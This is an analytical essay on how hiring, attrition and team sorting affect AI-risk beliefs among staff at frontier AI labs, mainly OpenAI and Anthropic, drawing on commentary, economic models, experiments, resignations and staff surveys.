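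Robinson wrote in the essay that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", a line that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) takes from TechCrunch's report. He must have joined around the spring of 2023, several months before the letter about Altman. If someone with that start date is among the longest-serving employees, most of OpenAI's present staff arrived later, and the average belief about risk at the company now depends mainly on whom it has hired since.

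## Who joins, who is hired and who works on safety

Selection can happen at three points. People decide whether to apply, the company decides whom to offer a job, and those with offers decide whether to accept. People worried about AI risk can drop out or be rejected along the way, and outsiders rarely learn at which point.

The three steps multiply. Let W be the number of worried people for each unworried one among those qualified for the job. If worried people apply at a times the rate of others, get offers at b times the rate and accept at c times the rate, then the same ratio among new hires is:

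W × a × b × c

Suppose one qualified person in five is worried, so W is 0.25. If worried people are 20% less likely than others to get through each of the three steps, the ratio falls to 0.128, and about 11% of new hires are worried instead of 20%. No single step would look very biased on its own. The company directly controls only b, so a lab whose interviewers never ask about risk, and wouldn't care about the answer, can still end up with few worried employees because worried people didn't apply.

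Any of the three rates can also be above one, in which case hiring makes the company more worried.

### Keen on AI and afraid of it

Someone who thinks AI will never become very powerful has little reason to fear it, and also has less reason than others to spend a career building it. Let T be a person's probability that AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and C their probability of a catastrophe if it does. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker AI, their overall probability of an AI catastrophe is T × C.

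A frontier lab probably appeals most to people with a high T and a low C, who expect the technology to be enormously important and expect it to go well. Their high T raises the average risk belief at the lab, while their low C lowers it. For example, an ordinary software engineer with a T of 10% and a C of 20% would have a risk belief of 2%. A lab recruit with a T of 60% and a C of 10% would be half as pessimistic about what powerful AI would do, but would have a risk belief of 6%.

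The same hiring could therefore leave a lab's staff more worried than other engineers but less worried than other people who expect AI to transform the world. A critic who calls them complacent and a recruiter who calls them unusually concerned could both be right if the critic is comparing them with independent safety researchers and the recruiter with the rest of the software industry.

### Kovarik's argument and an insider's reply

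Kovarik's blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how selective hiring could make a company reckless. Kovarik imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Such a company should take the gamble, because a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%.

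Employees of a company taking a dangerous gamble would presumably object, unless the company had hired people who underestimate the danger. In Kovarik's example, people's estimates of the risk vary randomly, and the company hires those whose estimates are low enough for them to accept the gamble. If applicants' estimates ranged evenly from 0 to 20%, for instance, and the company hired only people below 5%, its staff would put the risk at 2.5% on average. Every employee would sincerely believe that the gamble was safe enough, even though the average estimate among all applicants, 10%, would have been right.

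Kovarik also suggests that a company might hire people who are too shy to speak up. This would not change the average belief about risk inside the company, but it would reduce what Hirschman called voice, meaning objections raised from within. Either kind of hiring can happen without anyone intending its side effects, because companies compete and the practices that help them make money tend to survive.

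Kovarik thinks such mechanisms play some role in real AI companies, but presents the list as proof that a company like this could exist. Kovarik also says the overall effect in real labs might even favour responsible behaviour. The most useful evidence about an actual lab comes from a comment that leogao, a researcher at OpenAI, left below the post.

According to leogao, selective hiring is "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those inside who care a lot often become very stressed and leave largely because of the stress. leogao guesses that the "vast majority" of people at OpenAI do not see extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that "probably a majority" do not really take AGI itself seriously.

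Leogao gives no percentages for these guesses and mentions no poll or count. They are one person's impression of a large company, and people know most about the views of the colleagues they talk to. Still, an insider who takes the risk seriously has had more chance than an outsider to notice how many colleagues also take it seriously.

If leogao is right, the typical employee has a low T, and Kovarik's picture of people who have considered the gamble and accepted it fits only some of the staff, while many others have never given it much thought. Another commenter called it insane that lab heads say publicly that they could cause human extinction while most of their employees don't take this seriously. Leogao thought this was normal, and doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. In leogao's view, most people treat their work as just a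 job, and care about the pay, the work itself, their colleagues and their families.

A third commenter was not persuaded, because OpenAI had not always been like this. If worried people stop applying because of what they hear about a company, and the worried people already there feel sidelined and leave, then the company has in effect filtered them out. Leogao agreed that most worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, but thought that this was quite different from firing them. The only person leogao knew of who had arguably lost a job for acting on such beliefs was Leopold Aschenbrenner, in complicated circumstances. (The comment does not mention the three dismissals of October 2026, and was presumably written earlier.)

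Ordinary growth and filtering could each produce the same workforce. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many worried people applied each year, how many turned down offers, and how long those who joined stayed.

The only figure leogao gives is that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size in each year leogao had worked there, which fits its rise from 770 employees to 1,700 in the eleven months to October 2024. When a company doubles without losing anyone, newcomers make up half its workforce, and its average risk estimate moves halfway to theirs. If a company doubled every year, started at an average of 10% and hired only people at 5%, its average would fall to 7.5% after one year, 6.3% after two and 5.6% after three. According to leogao, fast growth also splits a company's culture, because people from Google or Amazon bring their old habits and cluster with others from the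 same place. A single average could then hide several groups with quite different views.

The thread also includes reasons a worried person might join. Leogao says people at OpenAI justify their work by arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't. Another commenter thinks many employees expect their company to reduce the danger if it succeeds, perhaps by lobbying for good policies or by showing that cheap precautions work. Someone who believes this can think the risk is high and still want a capabilities job. The commenter couldn't tell how mistaken this reasoning is, but found it worrying that people at so many companies each think theirs is the one that would use its power well.

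### Why managers hire people who agree with them

Kovarik points out that hiring could select for a belief even if nobody pays attention to it. The belief might affect judgements of "culture fit", or it might be common among people with some other quality the company wants. The economist Eric Van den Steen (2010) models how this can happen in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*. He argues that shared beliefs arise, often unintentionally, when firms screen applicants, when people choose firms that suit them, and when managers direct what their staff learn together.

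In a simplified version of the argument, an employee must choose between two courses of action, A and B, only one of which is right. The right choice is worth v to the firm and the wrong one is worth nothing. The manager assigns probability m, which is above one half, to A being right, and the employee assigns it probability e. They start from different assumptions, so neither treats the other's opinion as a reason to change their own. Both want the firm to succeed, and the employee chooses A if e is above one half and B if it is below.

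The manager expects an employee who agrees to produce m × v, and one who disagrees to produce (1 − m) × v. To the manager, agreement is therefore worth the difference:

(2m − 1) × v

If the manager is 80% sure that A is the right choice, they expect a like-minded employee to choose correctly 80% of the time and a dissenter 20% of the time. The manager therefore has reason to spend money on finding out which kind of person they are interviewing. Applicants who care about the firm's success have the same reason to look for a manager who shares their beliefs. Nobody in the model dislikes dissenters or wants a uniform workplace. Culture can be "a side-effect of other purposeful actions", according to Van den Steen's 2005 working paper of the same title.

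An outsider who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right sees no benefit in hiring people who prefer A, and considers the money spent on screening wasted. Van den Steen shows that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in making their staff alike.

Under the formula, agreement is worth more when v is large, so beliefs should be most alike among important employees and in firms whose staff make important decisions. Agreement is also worth more when the manager has strong beliefs. Van den Steen adds that managers should be choosier about early hires, and that a culture can persist despite turnover. A lab could therefore keep its outlook after replacing most of its staff, as long as whoever does the hiring still shares that outlook.

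This fits an AI lab imperfectly, because managers in the model care about beliefs that affect decisions at work. Whether an engineer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 30% has little effect on how well they fix slow code, so a manager has little reason to screen for it, but an executive's estimate strongly affects when they think an AI system is ready for release. The model therefore predicts weak selection on risk beliefs among ordinary engineers and strong selection near the top, where it would most change the influence-weighted average.

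Weak selection can still happen indirectly, even if no interviewer asks about catastrophe. Suppose a lab wants people who believe in releasing products early and fixing problems as they appear, the practice that David Robinson objected to at OpenAI. Of 100 applicants, 20 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 80 put it at 5%. If 40% of the worried applicants and 90% of the others believe in early release, 8 worried applicants and 72 others pass the screen. The worried share falls from 20% to 10%, and the group's mean estimate of the risk falls from 10% to 7.5%.

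Kovarik warns that this kind of explanation is easy to abuse. If a study finds no sign of selection, a critic can always reply that the real mechanism is even more indirect. Van den Steen's version is easier to test, since it would count against it if a lab's senior staff disagreed as much as its junior staff. He also attributes some uniformity to colleagues learning together and coming to believe similar things, which this report counts as a change of mind rather than selection.

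Leogao's account fits only part of Van den Steen's model. Van den Steen expects older, successful firms to be the most uniform, but leogao describes a successful firm that is splintering. This is likely because careful screening is slow. As leogao says, hiring is much harder for a company that accepts only people who share its outlook, and a firm that doubles every year can't be so selective.

### Experiments on work that people think is wrong

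Some people turn down lab jobs because they think the work is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied this kind of refusal in industries such as tobacco and weapons and in two laboratory experiments. (The lead author is Florian Schneider, not the Benjamin Schneider of the attraction-selection-attrition model.)

Researchers combined Swiss wage data from 2010 to 2016 with survey ratings of how immoral people considered various industries. Wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, after adjusting for differences between workers, jobs and industries. Because the researchers had chosen the industries, they repeated the analysis with a list chosen by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis. The premium was then 7.4% or 9.1%, depending on who rated the industries. These are correlations, and disreputable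 industries may pay more for reasons unrelated to morality.

The experiments removed that problem by varying only the job. In the first, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another person and a children's charity. Schneider and colleagues classified 66 of them as less concerned with morality because they lied at least once for gain and never against their own interest. All 240 then competed for work over 15 rounds in small markets, where the others in their market could see their photographs and employment records.

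The job was to write advice to a client who had to pick one of ten options. Nine earned the client money and paid for a child's malaria treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. Workers in some markets had to recommend a good option, and workers in the others had to recommend the bad one and state that it would save the most children.

The second experiment had 354 participants and tested whether people refuse such work because they want to prevent harm or because they don't want to do it themselves. Workers in the harmful job passed on a false statement about gun deaths and moved donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. This time refusing could not prevent the harm, because computer workers filled any vacant posts. Taking the job could reduce it, since a human worker could pay a small sum to move less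 money, which the computer workers never did. In a beneficial version of the job, workers moved donations the other way.

The table shows how often participants tried to get each job.

| Experiment and job | More concerned with morality | Less concerned with morality |
|---|---|---|
| First, harmful | 61.6% | 90.6% |
| First, neutral | almost always | almost always |
| Second, harmful | 79.4% | 96.8% |
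| Second, neutral | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Second, beneficial | 96.3% | 97.8% |

The less scrupulous participants were also more likely to be employed in the harmful jobs, by 27 percentage points in the first experiment and 22 in the second. Some participants refused these jobs, which made labour scarcer and raised wages. In the first experiment, the harmful job paid about 2.6 francs more per round than the neutral job, whose wage settled near 2.9 francs. In the second, it paid about half a franc more, and its wage was still 1.6 times that of the beneficial job in the last five rounds.

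The second experiment is more relevant to AI labs, because someone else would do the job if a participant refused. Many participants still refused, although they could have reduced the harm by taking the job. If worried engineers react the same way, some will stay away from a lab even if they accept that it will hire someone less careful in their place. That would support leogao's impression that many worried people refuse to join.

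The comparison is limited because nearly everyone in the experiments agreed about what was harmful. Only 11.6% of participants in the second experiment considered it ethical to move money to the gun lobby. Many capabilities staff, by contrast, think that their work is good and that advanced AI will cure diseases or make people richer. An engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero doesn't need a high salary to overcome moral objections to the work. High pay at AI labs is not evidence of an immorality premium, since companies would compete for such scarce skills anyway.

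The experiments also sorted people by how much they minded doing harm, which is different from their beliefs about risk. Someone with a strict conscience who thinks the risk is low can happily take a capabilities job, so a lab's staff needn't be less moral than other people. Among people who think the work is dangerous, those who most mind doing harm are the most likely to decline. The ones who join may therefore mind it unusually little, and be less likely to object than their risk beliefs alone would suggest. But someone who joins to make the company safer may be more willing than most to argue.

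Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find that people hired for the harmful job were 17 percentage points more likely to pay to reduce the harm than people in the beneficial job were to pay to increase the benefit. Higher wages seem to explain part of this. But across both jobs, workers with more concern for morality made these payments 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others, so their refusal to take the harmful job removed the people most likely to limit the damage. It is uncertain whether this would also be true at an AI lab, because the participants were playing for a few francs, while an engineer's decision can affect a whole career.

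### Who ends up on the safety team

Safety teams attract worried people, and they also have a reason to seek them out. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, a colleague posted *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI. The colleague hoped the team could keep hiring people who are excellent and "really get AGI risk". This is unusually direct evidence that someone at a lab wanted a safety team to recruit people partly for their beliefs. Advertising on that forum would have drawn worried applicants even if the post had mentioned only technical skills.

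It is only an informal notice for one team, and it doesn't show whom the team hired. Evidence about the rest of the company is thinner. According to OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), the company's head of recruiting in July 2025 was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had previously led Preparedness. So at least one person with a lot of influence over hiring had worked on catastrophic risk, which counts against any theory that labs leave recruitment to people who ignore the subject. But we can't tell from his career what interviewers ask or which applicants they reject.

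One commenter under Kovarik's post listed questions that insiders would need to answer, including whether an applicant's concern about catastrophe usually comes up during hiring and whether it affects the decision. No frontier lab seems to have published figures on this, or on how often interviewers steer worried candidates for capabilities jobs towards safety teams. Such steering is plausible, because a recruiter who hears a candidate talk at length about extinction might sincerely think the candidate would be happier on a safety team.

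Because of role sorting, people who build the models probably hear less disagreement. If the invented firm assigned jobs at random, about sixteen of its twenty worried people would be among the eighty capabilities staff. An unworried capabilities engineer who met five random teammates would then have a 69% chance of meeting at least one worried person. If sixteen of the worried people work on safety instead, only four work on capabilities, and the chance drops to 23%.

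More contact between teams might not help much. Kovarik suggests that a company could keep the relevant facts in separate teams, so that nobody sees the whole danger. Leogao doubts this explains much at OpenAI and doesn't think the missing information would worry many people. Teams in any big company stop talking to each other unless someone works to prevent it, and even when they do talk, they rarely change course without a lot of effort from senior managers.

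Sorting may also be weaker than team names suggest. Leogao says that safety work at OpenAI gets much more support if it also improves capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already in use. This shapes what researchers choose to study, and much of what the company calls alignment is about making the current model behave well. Someone can enjoy stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, and be good at it, without thinking that AI might kill everyone. If safety teams fill up with such people, their average beliefs about risk will move closer to those of the rest of the company, and the number of safety staff will overstate how many worried people work there.

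## Anthropic: founded by people who left, then enlarged by hiring

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president. According to several former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some of these sources said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part.

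Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, who use evidence to work out how charity can help people most and who came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers facing humanity. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its early staff was therefore drawn heavily from people already worried about AI, and it has since hired thousands of others.

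### Leaving one lab for another

The arithmetic for a single company doesn't account for where people go when they leave. If they join or found another lab, the average across all labs stays the same. Suppose the ten worried people who resigned from the invented firm start a company together. The old firm's mean falls from 10% to 7.8% and the new firm's mean is 30%, but the mean across all hundred people is still 10%. The disagreement was all between colleagues before the split, but now 44% of the variance in beliefs lies between the two companies. An observer comparing the worried company with the relaxed one might think that each had shaped its employees' views.

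A move can even lower the average risk estimate at both labs. If someone who puts the risk at 20% leaves a lab with a mean of 10% for one with a mean of 30%, both means fall, because 20% is above the first lab's mean and below the second's. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the comedian that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Two labs could therefore both report that their staff had become less worried even though nobody had changed their mind.

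Jan Leike left OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders had, and joined Anthropic within weeks, in May 2024. John Schulman followed in August, then left about six months later for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Their departures from OpenAI probably lowered the average level of concern about risk there a little, but didn't change the industry's average, since both still worked for companies that build AI models. Dylan Scandinaro moved in the other direction: he left Anthropic in 2026 and ran OpenAI's Preparedness team.

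Whether this sorting makes AI safer depends on how labs affect one another. If the least cautious lab sets the pace for everyone, safety suffers when the people most likely to object there leave for a competitor. Anthropic is betting that a careful lab can influence the others. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially and by making safety something companies compete on.

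### From about forty people to more than five thousand

Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls about forty people in the office when he started there in the autumn of 2022. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reports that the headcount rose from 85 to 300 within one year, probably 2023. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data company, estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* that it had reached about 4,747 by June 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, gave a figure of 3,500 in October, while Nolan put it above 5,000 in late November. Anthropic was growing throughout, so the October figure was probably out of date or counted people differently.

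*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, provides the best evidence on who joined. A Chinese summary of its findings, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), adds that Anthropic tripled in size over the previous year, so at least two-thirds of its employees had been there for less than a year.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) notes that he based this on the company's age and rapid growth, and that it is not a figure from Anthropic. The estimate is plausible, because if a company triples in a year at a steady rate and nobody leaves, half its staff will have been there for less than about seven and a half months (ln 2/ln 3 of a year). Slower growth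 would lengthen the median, and replacing people who leave would shorten it. Because the estimate comes from the growth rate, it is not independent evidence about turnover.

Even if all of the first 300 employees had stayed, they would be only 6% of a staff of 5,000. If they all put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and everyone hired later put it at 5%, the company's mean would be 6.5%. If the later hires put it at 15%, the mean would be 15.9%. The mean therefore depends mainly on how worried the later hires are.

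Anthropic's reputation for caution may attract unusually worried engineers, while its high pay and success may attract ordinary ones. Its donation matching could help attract effective altruists. According to an employee's comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the company matches relatively early employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. If generous matching attracts people who want to give their money away, they now have less reason to join.

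Technical teams also fell from 61% of the workforce to 56%, according to *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues attribute this partly to the natural growth of business functions as a company gets larger. If the fall happened while the company tripled, nearly half of the net increase in staff was non-technical. Salespeople and accountants may worry about extinction as much as researchers do, but their jobs give them less reason to have thought about it.

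The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, largely because Anthropic's AI model, Claude, now does much of the work that junior engineers used to do. In April, about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. If that continues, dilution will slow. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. This could unintentionally strengthen selection on risk beliefs, because interviewers agree much less about what good judgement is than about whether a program runs.

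Anthropic could probably check whether each year's hires are less worried about risk than the previous year's. It has most of the data it would need, since the study drew on employment records, staff surveys and interviewers' scorecards. But the published findings are about output, seniority and the organisation of work.

Hiring also matters less where new employees have little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders together 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. If the founders put the risk at 25% and all other voters put it at 8%, the average weighted by votes is 16.5%, and the founders' estimate counts for about half of that average however many people the company hires. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the board, and its trustees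 are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. But managers, not shareholders, decide how long to test a model, and many of them may be recent hires.

### What people inside describe

By Vendrov's account, the early staff already had different motives. When the office had about forty people, someone remarked at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about "x-risk", meaning risks to humanity's existence. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Worry about x-risk was normal enough for someone to assume that everyone there shared it.

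He also describes a request that may have filtered applicants. During hiring, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had done. He said yes, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer. An applicant who wanted to get rich might have hesitated, so such a request could favour people with the founders' values even if the recruiter never asked about catastrophe. Another time, a co-founder complained on the company's messaging system that a sushi dinner had set the wrong tone, and suggested rice and beans.

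Vendrov soon doubted that his work mattered. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but found the company pursuing customer support contracts to pay for more research. Its approach to alignment made little sense to him. He stayed for a time because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he kept losing the arguments. He most feared a bureaucratic tyranny run by obedient AI systems, so an estimate of extinction risk would have left out much of his concern.

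He wrote the account from memory more than three years later, reconstructed the dialogue and changed identifying details. He warns that it covers one junior employee's experience over a few months and gives too much weight to emotional moments, and that he has little idea what the company is like today.

More recently, three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Dilution through hiring could explain this, but so could commercial pressure, as Anthropic was preparing for its November stock market debut. It is also unclear from five accounts how common this impression is. The company replied that it remained true to its vision of building AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center".

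Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post description of how he leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If these persuade people, a new employee with ordinary views may become more worried about AI risk after joining. This change of mind could partly or wholly offset the dilution from hiring. If a survey found a stable average at Anthropic, that could therefore be the result of two large effects in opposite directions.

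### Coxon leaves, and others agree with him

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This is closer to capabilities work than to safety work, so role sorting had evidently not moved every worried person onto a safety team.

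Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he blamed them for different things. He said that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that staff at Anthropic understood the dangers well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His comparison fits the view that the two workforces hold different beliefs about risk, and he is one of the few people who have seen both from the inside. But he is only one observer, and he may have met different kinds of colleagues at each company.

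Coxon's account also suggests that employees' beliefs about risk may be a poor guide to how they behave. Kovarik imagined a reckless company that took risks because its employees underestimated the danger, whereas Coxon describes employees who see the danger and continue. If he is right, a lab could hire more people who worry about risk and still run the same risks, as long as those people feared its competitors more.

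Several current employees then publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

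Hubinger, Marks and Benton are clearly worried, but they stayed, which doesn't fit the simplest version of evaporative cooling, where worried people leave and calm ones remain. They also spoke up, partly because a colleague had left, so one person's exit led to more of what Hirschman called voice. Others had also spoken up while keeping their jobs. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately.

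None of this rules out that worried people leave Anthropic faster than others. Mrinank Sharma had resigned from its safeguards team in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", and others may have left without saying anything. The three who backed Coxon all work on safety, where we would expect role sorting to place worried people, and their views can't be taken to represent those of thousands of colleagues in sales or engineering. Measuring selective exit would require comparing how long worried and unworried employees stay.

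One resignation barely changes the average level of concern in a company of this size. Marks's more general claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" may matter more. If that is true at Anthropic, the average weighted by influence is higher than the plain average, and dilution has affected the lower ranks more than the people who make decisions. Dilution could itself produce this pattern if the early, worried staff now hold the senior jobs. Promotion could too, if leaders prefer people who think as they do, as in Van den Steen's model. Or senior people may have become more worried because they have seen more evidence. Comparing recently hired executives with long-serving ones would help, because if dilution explains the pattern, only the long-serving ones should be unusually worried.

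### Stay or leave?

When a worried employee moves from one lab to another, the industry's average level of worry stays the same, but it falls slightly if the employee gives up lab work altogether. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people to leave lab work in his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The case for leaving is strongest if safety research cannot keep up with the effort to build more capable models. A safety job may then have almost no practical effect, while the company can use the person who holds it to reassure regulators and attract other idealistic recruits. Someone who leaves stops lending the company their reputation, can work for a government or an independent evaluator, and can criticise the company without risking their salary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows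 think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who agree with them are unlikely to want to make the company look safer.

Coxon's resignation is evidence that leaving can attract attention. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, and American and British politicians responded almost at once, by Lichtenberg's account. But Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, so resignations do not reliably get this much attention. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered, since the public had already turned against data centres. Another difference was that people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said. If their support made him more credible, he needed some worried colleagues to stay, so his case does not clearly favour either leaving or staying.

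Joe Carlsmith made one of the fullest cases for joining Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he studied the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would be allowed to build it with present knowledge. He had the impression that he worried substantially more about misaligned AI than the median employee or leader at Anthropic. If so, hiring him raised the company's average level of worry, though he formed this impression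 before he started working there.

Carlsmith joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. Frontier labs can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race, although he was less sure than he would like. His decision did not depend entirely on Anthropic doing more good than harm, he thought, because some people do good work inside organisations that are harmful overall.

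Some people argue that safety-minded people should concentrate on restraining AI development. Carlsmith replied that a pause is useful largely because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. He also thought that people inside labs can promote restraint. He gave more ground to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, which encourages groupthink and can make others reluctant to criticise the company. He was willing to add to the problem because he thought Anthropic was a much better place for him to do this particular job than anywhere else.

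He relied partly on his contract to protect his independence. He agreed to get approval for writing about his own work at Anthropic, but can otherwise publish freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He had also published his main views before he joined, and planned to keep talking to people who disagree. He acknowledged that people absorb the views of those around them, but would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right.

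Readers who commented on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* pressed him hardest on money. One argued that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on their own decisions, and that friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider were stronger biases. Another reader pointed out that people are poor judges of what influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the equity for now, both to donate and for personal reasons such as security and family.

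He also noted that if custom required safety staff to give up their equity while capabilities staff kept theirs, researchers who care about both safety and money would have more reason to choose capabilities jobs. The safety team would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might lose some of the people it needs. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this.

Another argument for staying is that capabilities researchers may take danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about it than if they only talk to each other. Worried employees can also keep track of what a lab is doing, leave a record of their objections and report serious misconduct. They would already be in place if the company's politics changed. Critics reply that these benefits are imaginary if nobody acts on them, and that an employee who waits for unmistakable proof of danger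 before speaking out may wait too long.

Most of this disagreement is about facts, beginning with what Anthropic would do without its worried staff. In October 2026, Amodei defended the company's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei's examples of sacrifices included support for a California safety law and strict filters against biological weapons. He argued that a responsible company raises standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. Calvin's list of worrying conduct included heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it no choice, and that its safety culture, though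 relatively strong, is still inadequate.

Neither list of the company's actions shows how much of what it did was due to worried employees. A decision that leaders reversed after staff objected would be better evidence for staying. The case for leaving would be stronger if the company made the same choices after its objectors had gone.

The two sides also need to know who would replace the people who leave. If the replacement is equally skilled and less worried, the lab loses a critic and gains nothing in safety. If good replacements are scarce, a safety researcher's departure slows safety work, while the departure of someone like Coxon slows the training of more capable models, so the same advice could have opposite effects on different teams. A company of 5,000 can easily absorb one resignation, but a few hundred at once might force it to change its policy, or might leave it with hardly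 anyone inclined to object.

The lunch-table argument depends on who influences whom. Vendrov had persuasive colleagues and suppressed his doubts. A worried person on a relaxed team might do the same, and the lab would then gradually lose its critic even if that person stayed. Carlsmith said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, but he would be making that judgment after months or years among the people he had worried might change his mind.

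## What surveys of AI company staff show

Carlsmith, Coxon and leogao have each described what people at a frontier lab believe, based only on the colleagues they had met. A good survey would replace these impressions with numbers, but it would need to collect much more than the staff's average belief to reveal a composition effect.

The surveyors would have to ask each person how likely a clearly defined catastrophe is, and record the person's employer, team and start date. They would have to repeat the question, link each person's answers across the years, and keep the answers of people who later left. They could then calculate the terms of the decomposition: how worried the leavers were, how worried the newcomers were on arrival, and how much the stayers' views changed.

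A single survey split by length of service can't show whether a lab's new hires are more or less worried than earlier hires were when they joined, because it misses people who have left. Suppose a lab hired 100 people in 2023, of whom twenty put the risk at 30% and eighty at 5%, for an average of 10%. Ten of the worried twenty have since left, so the remaining ninety average 7.8%. If the people hired in 2026 also average 7.8%, a survey taken today would show no difference between the two groups, even though the 2026 hires' average is 2.2 points lower than the 2023 hires' average was when they joined.

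The survey also has to be large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented firm at the start, the average of 18 answers has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 2.4 points. With 1,334 answers, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI, resignations and hiring together lowered the mean by 0.8 points, which is only just large enough to detect by comparing two surveys of 1,334 people each.

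### Anthropic polls its own staff

The largest published survey of a frontier lab's employees, with 1,334 respondents, appears in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares Anthropic's staff with the American public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the method. Anthropic polled employees from every department between August 9 and 12. The polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, asking half of them about 2027 and half about 2030.

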